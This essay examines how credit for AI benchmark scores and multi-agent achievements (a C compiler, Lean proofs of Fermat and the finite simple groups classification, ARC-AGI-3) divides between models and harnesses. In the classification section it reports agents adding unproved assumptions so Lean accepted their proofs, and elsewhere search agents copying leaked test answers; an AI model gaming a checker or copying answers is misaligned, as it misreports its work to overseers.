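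Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. Anthropic tested its models on it with and without a set of tools that included web search and code execution:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% |

This is a rare case where credit can be divided almost cleanly between the model and the tools. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 adds 6.5 points without tools and 6.8 with them, so it hardly matters whether the model upgrade or the tools are counted first. But search and code were added together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain from tools.

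A search engine clearly replaces the skill being tested when the test is of what a model knows. But searching is part of an assistant's ability to answer expert questions, so a test of that ability without search would be of little use to someone choosing an assistant.

Tools made almost no difference on ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn from recent mathematics papers. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without them and 91.3% with them, a difference of one correct answer out of 196 (49 questions, each run four times). Opus 5 had less room to improve than on Humanity's Last Exam, but that only partly explains the small gain, because tools eliminated about a fifth of its errors on that exam and only one of 18 on ArXivMath.

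Even scores without tools can differ between evaluators. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 on ArXivMath gave a higher score than MathArena's. The MathArena team has found that subtle errors in settings can make a model score below its ability, and where possible it reproduces the developer's figure before publishing its own. MathArena doesn't allow tools on ArXivMath because the questions come from public papers that a model could find by searching.

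### Finding the answers online

A model with web access may find a test's answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), a study by the data company Scale AI, tested search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other sets of questions. For about 3% of questions, the agents found copies of the test with the answers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes finding answers this way from leaks into training data, because it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

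If 3% of answers leak, copying them all can add at most three points to the total score. The Claude models gained more than twice that from tools, so leaks on this scale can't explain most of the gain. But the 3% covers only copies on Hugging Face, and newer agents may search more thoroughly.

The most obvious kind of leak is a page with the exact answer, which reduces the task to looking it up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) also counts search results whose addresses reveal the name of the benchmark, and pages that give away the context of a question. These still leave the model some work to do.

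For its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It also had Opus 4.8 check every transcript for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. This is much better than a blocklist alone, though it relies on Opus 4.8 to detect the copying.

Switching off the internet is simpler when the test allows it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind did so for Aletheia, its mathematics research agent, which scored 95.1% on a set of olympiad-level proofs. Outsiders can't always do this. Huang and Yang left Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, Grok-4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro out of their study partly because they couldn't turn off web search in those products, and solutions to the problems were already online.

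Search can also get credit for answers the model learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test that uses only facts from the previous 90 days, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Human testers find it about as hard as the older BrowseComp, but the models do worse on it. On the older test, the agents apparently often had the answer from training and used the web to confirm it.

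## Software and proofs produced by teams of agents

Olympiad problems take hours, but in 2026 AI agents also finished projects that would have taken people years, with dozens or even hundreds of agents working in parallel for days or weeks. Headlines tend to name only the model, as in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, although people had also built software to divide the work among the agents, store the results and check them.

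| Project | Underlying model | Supplied by the harness or its builders | Check on the result | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | a loop, task locks, tests, an existing compiler | test suites, compiling real programs | earlier Claude models, perhaps in other harnesses |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | internal Anthropic model | the Prove2Me platform | Lean | failed attempts without Prove2Me |
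| Fermat again, November 2026 | early Claude Fable 5.2 | a shared database, 60 statements, 47 proved lemmas | Lean | the first run, which differed in many ways |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | undisclosed mix | AxiomProver, a blueprint | Lean | none public |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, November 2026 | non-public Anthropic model | the company's research system | Lean, human experts | none public |
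| RSA factoring records, September 2026 | models in Devin and Claude agents | coding tools, existing factoring software | multiplication | none public |

### What a team adds to the same model

Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If the harness checks each step separately and sends back only the failed steps, the model needs an average of 40 single-step attempts. The model is the same in both cases. Giving the steps to 20 agents saves time but doesn't reduce the total work.

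Choosing among attempts helps in a similar way. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, but the harness must then select the correct attempt. OpenAI's system for the 2024 programming olympiad missed about 149 points because it did not select correct programs it had already written.

Both calculations assume that the model has some chance of succeeding at every step and that somebody has found the right 20 steps. Finding those steps may be the hardest part of the proof, so how to divide the credit depends partly on whether the agents split up the problem themselves or received a list of steps.

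Adding agents can also make results worse. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Each of those separate agents served a different user, so the result may not apply to a team with one goal. However, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as peers. Much of the software in these projects removes the need for agents to work as peers.

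### A compiler guided by another compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

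The harness uses a simple loop that starts a new session whenever an agent finishes one. Agents claim tasks by writing a small file to a shared folder, and no agent coordinates the others. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, spent most of the effort on the tests and feedback around the agents. The tests print only a few lines, because long output would fill the context window. By default they run on a small random sample, because Claude would otherwise spend hours testing. When the agents began to break old features while adding new ones, Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

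While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an existing C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

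This is the best evidence in the project of what the harness contributed, because agents using the same model were stuck before the change and made progress after it. The comparison with GCC didn't reveal how to repair anything, so the repairs are the model's work. But finding the faulty file is a large part of a programmer's job, and the harness did much of that here. The method also requires a finished compiler to compare against, so the project is better evidence that agents can rebuild a known kind of program than that they can write one that has no working version yet.

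Claude's finished compiler also calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, and the demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This suggests the better model mattered a lot, but Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same harness. If Opus 4.5 worked without the GCC comparison, it may have stopped at the same obstacle as Opus 4.6.

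Four short runs would do much to settle this. The project's history is public, so someone could go back to the version where the agents got stuck on the kernel and have each model continue from there, once with GCC and once without. That should cost much less than repeating the whole project.

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the tests don't measure the efficiency of the programs it produces, which are less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who is known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to a summary by Willison (2026). Lattner thinks that AI is automating implementation, which makes design more important. That fits this project, since Carlini designed the tests and the agents wrote the code that had to pass them.

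### Two runs at Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents ran on an internal model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

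DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, says its platform made the proof possible for Claude. The group has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account supports the claim. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, and that the effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me.

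*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents share the work of proving theorems. The platform stores each theorem separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a theorem once it is posted. An agent may prove a theorem by relying on smaller ones that are still unproved, and each of these becomes a task that any agent can take. When agents have proved all the smaller theorems, the platform automatically marks the larger one as proved. An agent can therefore work on one piece without compiling the rest, and a shared graph shows what is still open.

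According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents stated and proved the intermediate theorems, though they also adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects and built on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The platform didn't supply the mathematics, but it seems to have helped the model use an ability it already had by giving the agents a reliable shared memory.

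The comparison with the failed attempts is informative but imperfect. Anthropic doesn't specify which model those attempts used or how long they lasted, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from them.

A second run made the platform seem less important. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing them. Their harness consisted of general tools, mainly a shell, a file editor, Lean, a shared code repository and a database where they could claim tasks and leave notes.

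On the same day, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed the result among the new models' achievements, saying they had "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". That description leaves out what the agents started with. They received statements of the final theorem and 59 milestones, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier project. Although their tools were general, this starting material was specific to the theorem. Gemini had a similar advantage in its second run through Pokémon Blue, because its harness contained lessons from the first.

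The runs partly fill in a table like the one for two models and two harnesses:

| | Without Prove2Me | With Prove2Me |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | early attempts failed (exact model not stated) | proved in 11 days |
| Fable 5.2 | proved in 28.7 hours, with a head start | not reported |

The platform appears to have been enough to finish the proof. It is unclear whether the newer model was also enough, because the head start could explain the second success just as well. The speed is even harder to interpret, because the second team was many times larger.

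The missing experiment is to give the earlier model the second run's tools, statements and lemmas. The first run used about six billion tokens and the second a third of that, so repeating the second run would cost about $80,000 for output alone at Fable 5.2's launch price of $40 per million output tokens. A much cheaper version would test each model on a handful of the 59 milestones, with and without the 47 lemmas, and count how many it proves within a fixed budget.

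Hardware could also distort such a comparison. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Someone who saw only the number of finished proofs might have blamed the model for problems caused by the hardware.

The second proof is only one-seventh as long as the first. Part of that difference comes from Prove2Me, so it isn't evidence that the newer model is a better mathematician. About 2.5 million of the first proof's 13 million lines were automatically generated boilerplate. Because agents proved each theorem in isolation, they kept rewriting the same material, and Claude later estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of others. Removing the boilerplate and the copies would still leave more than half of the original, so the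 newer model, the borrowed lemmas or the new way of working must account for the rest of the difference.

Smaller projects on Prove2Me have the same problem. Six agents running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines, using about $400 worth of subscriptions. An earlier swarm of 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 without the platform had formalised a different textbook in 130,000 lines, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Chen and colleagues rightly warn that the costs aren't comparable and that the data cannot separate the benefit of newer models from that of the platform. Testing one model in different harnesses could separate the two, but they leave that experiment to future work.

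### What an automatic checker certifies

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not where it came from. The files adapted from human projects, the remains of the failed attempts and the agents' new lemmas all passed the same check. Dividing the credit requires other records, such as the list of files that existed beforehand, the agents' logs and the instructions people gave them.

A checker is also part of the harness during the work. An agent can use it to find out immediately whether a step holds, and the harness can use it to discard failures, which is why so many retries can help. A long proof finished with Lean is therefore weaker evidence of what the model could do without Lean. Claude Opus 5's proofs at the 2026 mathematics olympiad are better evidence of that because the model wrote them without tools.

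Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the originals. For Fermat, Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the agents had proved the right theorem, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof.

The intermediate statements needed checking too, because an agent can waste days trying to prove something false. In the first Fermat run, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning through a case, and another found the counterexample by computation. Both ran the same model, so the team caught the error because of how it organised the work. The model still had to be good enough to find the counterexample.

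### A classification without a named model

The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

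机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that Axiom's own system, AxiomProver, coordinated the agents, which ran on a changing mix of models. Axiom has not named the models, so outsiders can't credit any particular one. The result is impressive evidence about Axiom's system, but it doesn't show what a typical leading model can do in an ordinary harness.

The agents began with a blueprint of 108 milestones that drew on 139 papers and books, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom also broke the project into about 380 tasks before the first agents started. About 1.2 million lines, less than 3% of the total, came from an earlier formalisation project. The finished proof draws on 715 papers and books, so the agents must have had a great deal to do that wasn't in the initial blueprint.

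Early on, some agents made their tasks easier by adding assumptions that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the resulting proofs because the conclusions did follow from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these assumptions. Someone had to compare what the agents had proved with what the project needed, and more agents or a stricter proof checker wouldn't have solved this problem.

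On 13 October, dozens of agents produced code all day but finished only one of the project's larger tasks. Axiom responded by splitting the remaining problems into smaller pieces and requiring agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the original result, and the project was complete less than two weeks later. As with the Linux kernel, dividing the work better seems to have helped agents that were stuck. But Axiom kept changing its mix of models, so a better model may also have contributed.

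Besides translating, the agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper by John Walter, so the project needed another route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem. After Axiom consulted two specialists, one of whose earlier theories suggested an approach, the agents constructed and proved a new result that filled the gap. Lean can confirm that the result is correct, but it can't show how much of the idea came from the specialists.

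It is still unknown whether AxiomProver was necessary or whether a good model in an ordinary coding agent could have followed the same blueprint. Anyone could begin to test this by deleting the proofs of a few milestones and asking a named model to replace them, with access to the earlier parts of the project. The model would need to work without internet access, and ideally its training data would end before Axiom published those proofs. Axiom could then run the same model on the same milestones in AxiomProver. Comparing the results on even a few milestones would give better evidence of AxiomProver's contribution than the 43 million lines do.

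### A conjecture and two factoring records

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that human experts had gone through and understood it.

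In The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, a co-founder describes the company's goal as an AI system that "reasons like a theorist" and validates results like a computational physicist. That description covers the whole system, so we can't use it to separate the contribution of Anthropic's model from that of the company's software. The model might have found the proof with little more than a loop and access to Lean, or the company's software might have led it to an idea it would otherwise have missed.

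A three-day run is short enough to repeat. Anthropic or Physical Superintelligence could give the same model the conjecture in a plain harness, with the same amount of computation and no internet access. Several attempts would be better than one, because a single failure could be bad luck. Outsiders can't do this without access to the model, and newer models will become less suitable as the published proof enters their training data.

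The RSA factoring records relied heavily on older software. Each RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, and the challenge is to find them. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit one on 19 September. The record before these two, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Anyone can check the answers by multiplying the primes.

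The agents adapted existing open-source factoring programs to run on graphics processors and ran them on idle machines. The records depended on the original programmers' work, the agents' changes and a large amount of hardware. They are weak evidence of whether Claude is better than Devin, because the second team had a different number to factor and may have had more computing power.

A much smaller number would be enough to measure what the agents added. Someone could factor it with the original software and then with the adapted version, each on the hardware it was written for, and compare the cost. Running the adapted version on several kinds of machine would show how much of the saving depends on the hardware. To separate the model's contribution from that of the coding agent around it, one could give several models the same adaptation task in the same harness and time the programs they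 produce. Unlike a factorization, which is either right or wrong, the running times would show how much better one model's work was than another's.

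## ARC-AGI-3: one model, several harnesses, very different scores

Few of the projects by teams of agents included a second run of the same model in different software. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, has several such comparisons. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The results also started a long argument about which harnesses a fair test should allow.

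### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows the player a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few buttons, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects such as keys, and they change only when the player acts.

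Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" and uses them to test commercial models, which requires sending them to the companies' servers. It reserves another 55 for its own competition. Claude Fable 5 had evidently read a walkthrough of Pokémon FireRed, but players of the hidden games can't have read one for those.

The score depends on how many moves a model makes compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it divides a typical good human's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing.

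This formula makes the choice of harness matter more. If a harness halves the number of moves an inefficient model needs, the score for that level quadruples. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at length or, if the harness allows it, test a plan in code before making a move without lowering its score.

ARC Prize also ends a run once the model has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a solution that slow would earn at most about 4% for the level. But a model that reaches the limit on an early level cannot attempt the later ones, which are worth more.

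### Why ARC Prize began with a minimal harness

ARC Prize tested people without preparation or tools, and it wanted to test models the same way, so that it would measure the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who had prepared it for the games. To show how far preparation could go, the foundation announced a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no model.

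A 2025 contest had already shown that a system could do fairly well with little understanding. The winning system, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, and no language model. When the full benchmark came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

ARC Prize's official leaderboard used a thin harness, though ARC Prize wrote that it would not use one. ARC Prize told the model in a short prompt that it was playing a game and should try to win. The harness carried out the last action in each reply and included the whole reply in the next turn's input, so the model could leave itself notes. It offered no tools, though ARC Prize acknowledged that a provider could be running tools behind its own interface, where outsiders can't see them.

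The foundation also avoided elaborate harnesses because of experimental results. It had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the minimal setup and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University, which let the model use Python to search the record of its past moves. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% in both setups.

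ARC Prize concluded from this that models can read the games well enough in their current format, and that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% on TR87 supports the first conclusion, at least for that game. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so that score is also an example of success carrying over. The harness produced a huge gain in one new game and none in another.

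### Symbolica's first-day entry

The AI company Symbolica published a much higher score on launch day. Its *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games in a harness built with Agentica, the company's toolkit for agents. The harness had a coordinator that left all the playing to subagents. They returned short summaries, which kept the coordinator's context from filling up.

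Symbolica reported that its agent's run cost $1,005, compared with $8,900 for Opus 4.6 in the minimal setup, where it scored about 0.25%. Both runs used the same model, and the run with the harness used a lower reasoning setting, so the gain did not come from a better model or more spending. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels (62%), but its score was much lower because it used many more moves than people on some levels and missed many of the later ones.

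The dispute was about whether the harness was general. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv pointed out that the entry didn't qualify for the official leaderboard, but relayed Symbolica's statement that the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A developer who had worked on early versions of Agentica defended the entry, writing that the toolkit works with any application but that each application needs its own tools and instructions for using them.

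Chollet was right about the entry, though the developer was also right about the toolkit. Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* lists separate implementations for ARC-AGI-3 and for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles. The 36% score came from the implementation written to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, not from the general toolkit.

Symbolica's scores for individual games help show whether the company had tuned the harness to games it already knew. Three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, were available before the launch. The agent averaged 34.0% on those and 36.4% on the other 22. This is only rough evidence because the games differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the harness contained solutions to the three. The harness could still have contained advice that helps with this whole type of game, which would have raised the scores on all 25. ARC Prize also objects to that kind of preparation.

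Whether such advice is cheating depends on what people use the score for. Symbolica's result is useful evidence that Opus 4.6 could solve many of the games with some written guidance, and the official 0.50% is badly misleading on that point. But Symbolica's result is poor evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of problem that nobody had prepared it for.

### OpenAI's two settings

For the next few months the official scores stayed very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes the foundation's review of 160 replays to find where the models went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record in July with only 7.8%.

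That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's attempts. At first its researchers saw what ARC Prize had seen, a model that thought for a long time about each move and made little progress. They then traced much of the trouble to the harness.

The harness discarded private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 moves to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the beginning of a level, including whatever it had discovered there, before it reached the end.

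OpenAI first connected the games to the Responses API, its current interface for developers, which retains reasoning from one move to the next. Sol then spent less time on each move and followed more consistent strategies. Next, OpenAI replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction. With both changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

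The experiment is good because the model and the games stayed the same, and neither setting contains information about the games. But OpenAI published no score with only one setting turned on, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The settings may well interact, since a model that retains more reasoning also fills its context window faster.

Because of the squaring, Sol could have tripled its score by using about 41% fewer moves on the levels it already solved, without solving any new ones. But OpenAI's demonstration game shows that part of the gain came from new levels. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game, and Sol solved all six with the new settings.

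The improvement also affects how people should read the earlier replays. If a harness deletes a model's plans, the model will look in replays as if it can't plan. Watching where an agent fails can be very informative, as it was in the Pokémon runs, but only if the observer knows what the agent could remember at that point.

ARC Prize measured Sol's 7.8% on the 55 semi-private games, while OpenAI's 13.3% and 38.3% are both for the public ones. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would show an almost fivefold increase, but it would combine the effect of the settings with that of a change of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar mistake when it compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. Opus 5's score was for the semi-private games in the official harness, so the two models had played different games with different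 software.

### Chollet's distinction

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer of the provider can use. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly meet this standard, but Symbolica's prompts don't.

The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet didn't quite say so in the quoted remarks, though he mentioned long discussions with OpenAI about how to test its models, especially with compaction. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but considered this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

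Running each model with its own company's memory features creates a parity problem. If Google's models scored higher than OpenAI's this way, the difference could come from the models or from the quality of Google's summaries, and readers couldn't tell which from the scores alone. Reporting the settings alerts readers to this problem but doesn't remove it. A shared minimal harness has its own parity problem, because it disadvantages a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than it disadvantages one that writes good notes.

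There is good reason to trust a company's general settings more than a harness made for a test. Millions of customers use those settings for other work, so the company can't easily adapt them to one set of puzzles without making its product worse. ARC Prize applies similar reasoning in its *Official Testing Policy*, which requires commercial providers on its verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, on the grounds that such companies are under commercial pressure to make models that work in general.

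However, the same reasoning would admit plenty of software that doesn't come from a model's provider. A widely used coding agent isn't made for ARC-AGI-3 either, and anyone can use it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up behind the providers' own interfaces, as happened when prompting models to reason step by step became part of OpenAI's o1. Chollet's rule therefore has the same weakness as counting everything on the provider's side as the model. It effectively excludes knowledge of the test, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining work the model does.

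### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize began reporting two kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does:

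| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The usual summary, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each column, so it compares maximum effort with high effort. The Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points when effort is held at maximum and 80.5 points when it is held at low. This is an interaction of the kind described earlier, between the harness and a setting of the model, so no single number describes how much the adapter raises Astra's score.

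Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, where every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. Part of the reason is that scores can't exceed 100%, so extra reasoning had very little room to help in the adapter. The small differences between the adapter scores are also unreliable because ARC Prize runs each test only once, so they give no good reason to think that Astra plays better at high effort than at max.

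Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as it did with low effort. ARC Prize offers no explanation. Possibly, with private reasoning switched off, the model worked things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness can carry forward. At low effort, it may have done that work in private reasoning that was then lost. The difference could also be chance. Comparing the notes in the public replays at the two settings would be an easy way to investigate.

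Retained reasoning may not explain all of the adapter's gains. In the bottom row, where effort was set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from keeping more of the conversation itself and compacting it when it grew too long.

The higher scores did not come from extra computation, although a harness can raise scores that way, as the repeated attempts in olympiad entries did. The higher-scoring harness cost less at all six settings, and at max effort the Provider Adapter cut the bill by about a third. ARC Prize found that runs with the adapter were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens across the public and semi-private games, counting only cases that Astra solved in both harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra apparently had to work out the same things repeatedly.

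In the Provider Adapter, total cost also fell as reasoning effort rose, presumably because thinking longer about each move saved enough moves to offset the added cost. Even so, the run at max effort cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs also cost well over the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

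Astra played better than most people in the Provider Adapter. At max effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This seems a fairer comparison with people than the Standard result, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But the testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats Astra's separate run in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

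Under the tests set out earlier, Astra deserves most of the credit for the ability that the Provider Adapter revealed. The adapter contains no maps, rules or strategies for these games. It selects which parts of a long conversation to keep, but Astra still had to discover how each game worked and plan every move.

### The comparison in the headlines

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are from the semi-private games, but Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the minimal harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the news site TNW, corrects the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

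That is still a large improvement, about eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold. This comparison may not be exact either. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness eventually dropped old messages, whereas ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as letting a model keep its chosen notes throughout a game. If ARC Prize improved the harness in between, some of the eightfold increase came from that change.

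TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. If the harness alone had produced the 99.9%, the same features should have helped other models nearly as much. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment. That experiment used the public games, so the difference of about 60 points isn't a precise measure, but it is far too large to support the idea that the model hardly mattered. Astra needed both its own ability and a harness that preserved its reasoning.

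The reported scores also varied by source. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a score of 98.6%, and the published announcement gave 99.99%. The first number matches ARC Prize's run at max effort. The second is slightly above the 99.95% in *Results*, ARC Prize's list of scores. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the published table has 62.7%. These discrepancies matter much less than leaving out the name of the harness.

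### Perfect scores with Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games in July, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributes the lead to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It also reports that the model translated the puzzles into algebra and solved five games that no earlier model had. Within weeks, two other organisations had reached about 100% with Opus 5 in their own harnesses.

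NVIDIA (2026) used AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that can step in when the main agent stops making progress. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA presents this as raising Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%" and describes AVO as a general agent that needed changes only to its tools and evaluation.

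Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The software stored the current board in one file and the game's history in another. Opus 5 could search these files and write and run scripts. It wrote its planned moves to a third file, and the software carried them out and recorded the results. Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts.

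Strands also compares its score with the official 30.16%. In both cases, the apparent gain of about 70 points reflects both the harness and the switch from the semi-private games to the public ones. TNW repeats NVIDIA's comparison in the same article that corrects the one between Astra and Sol.

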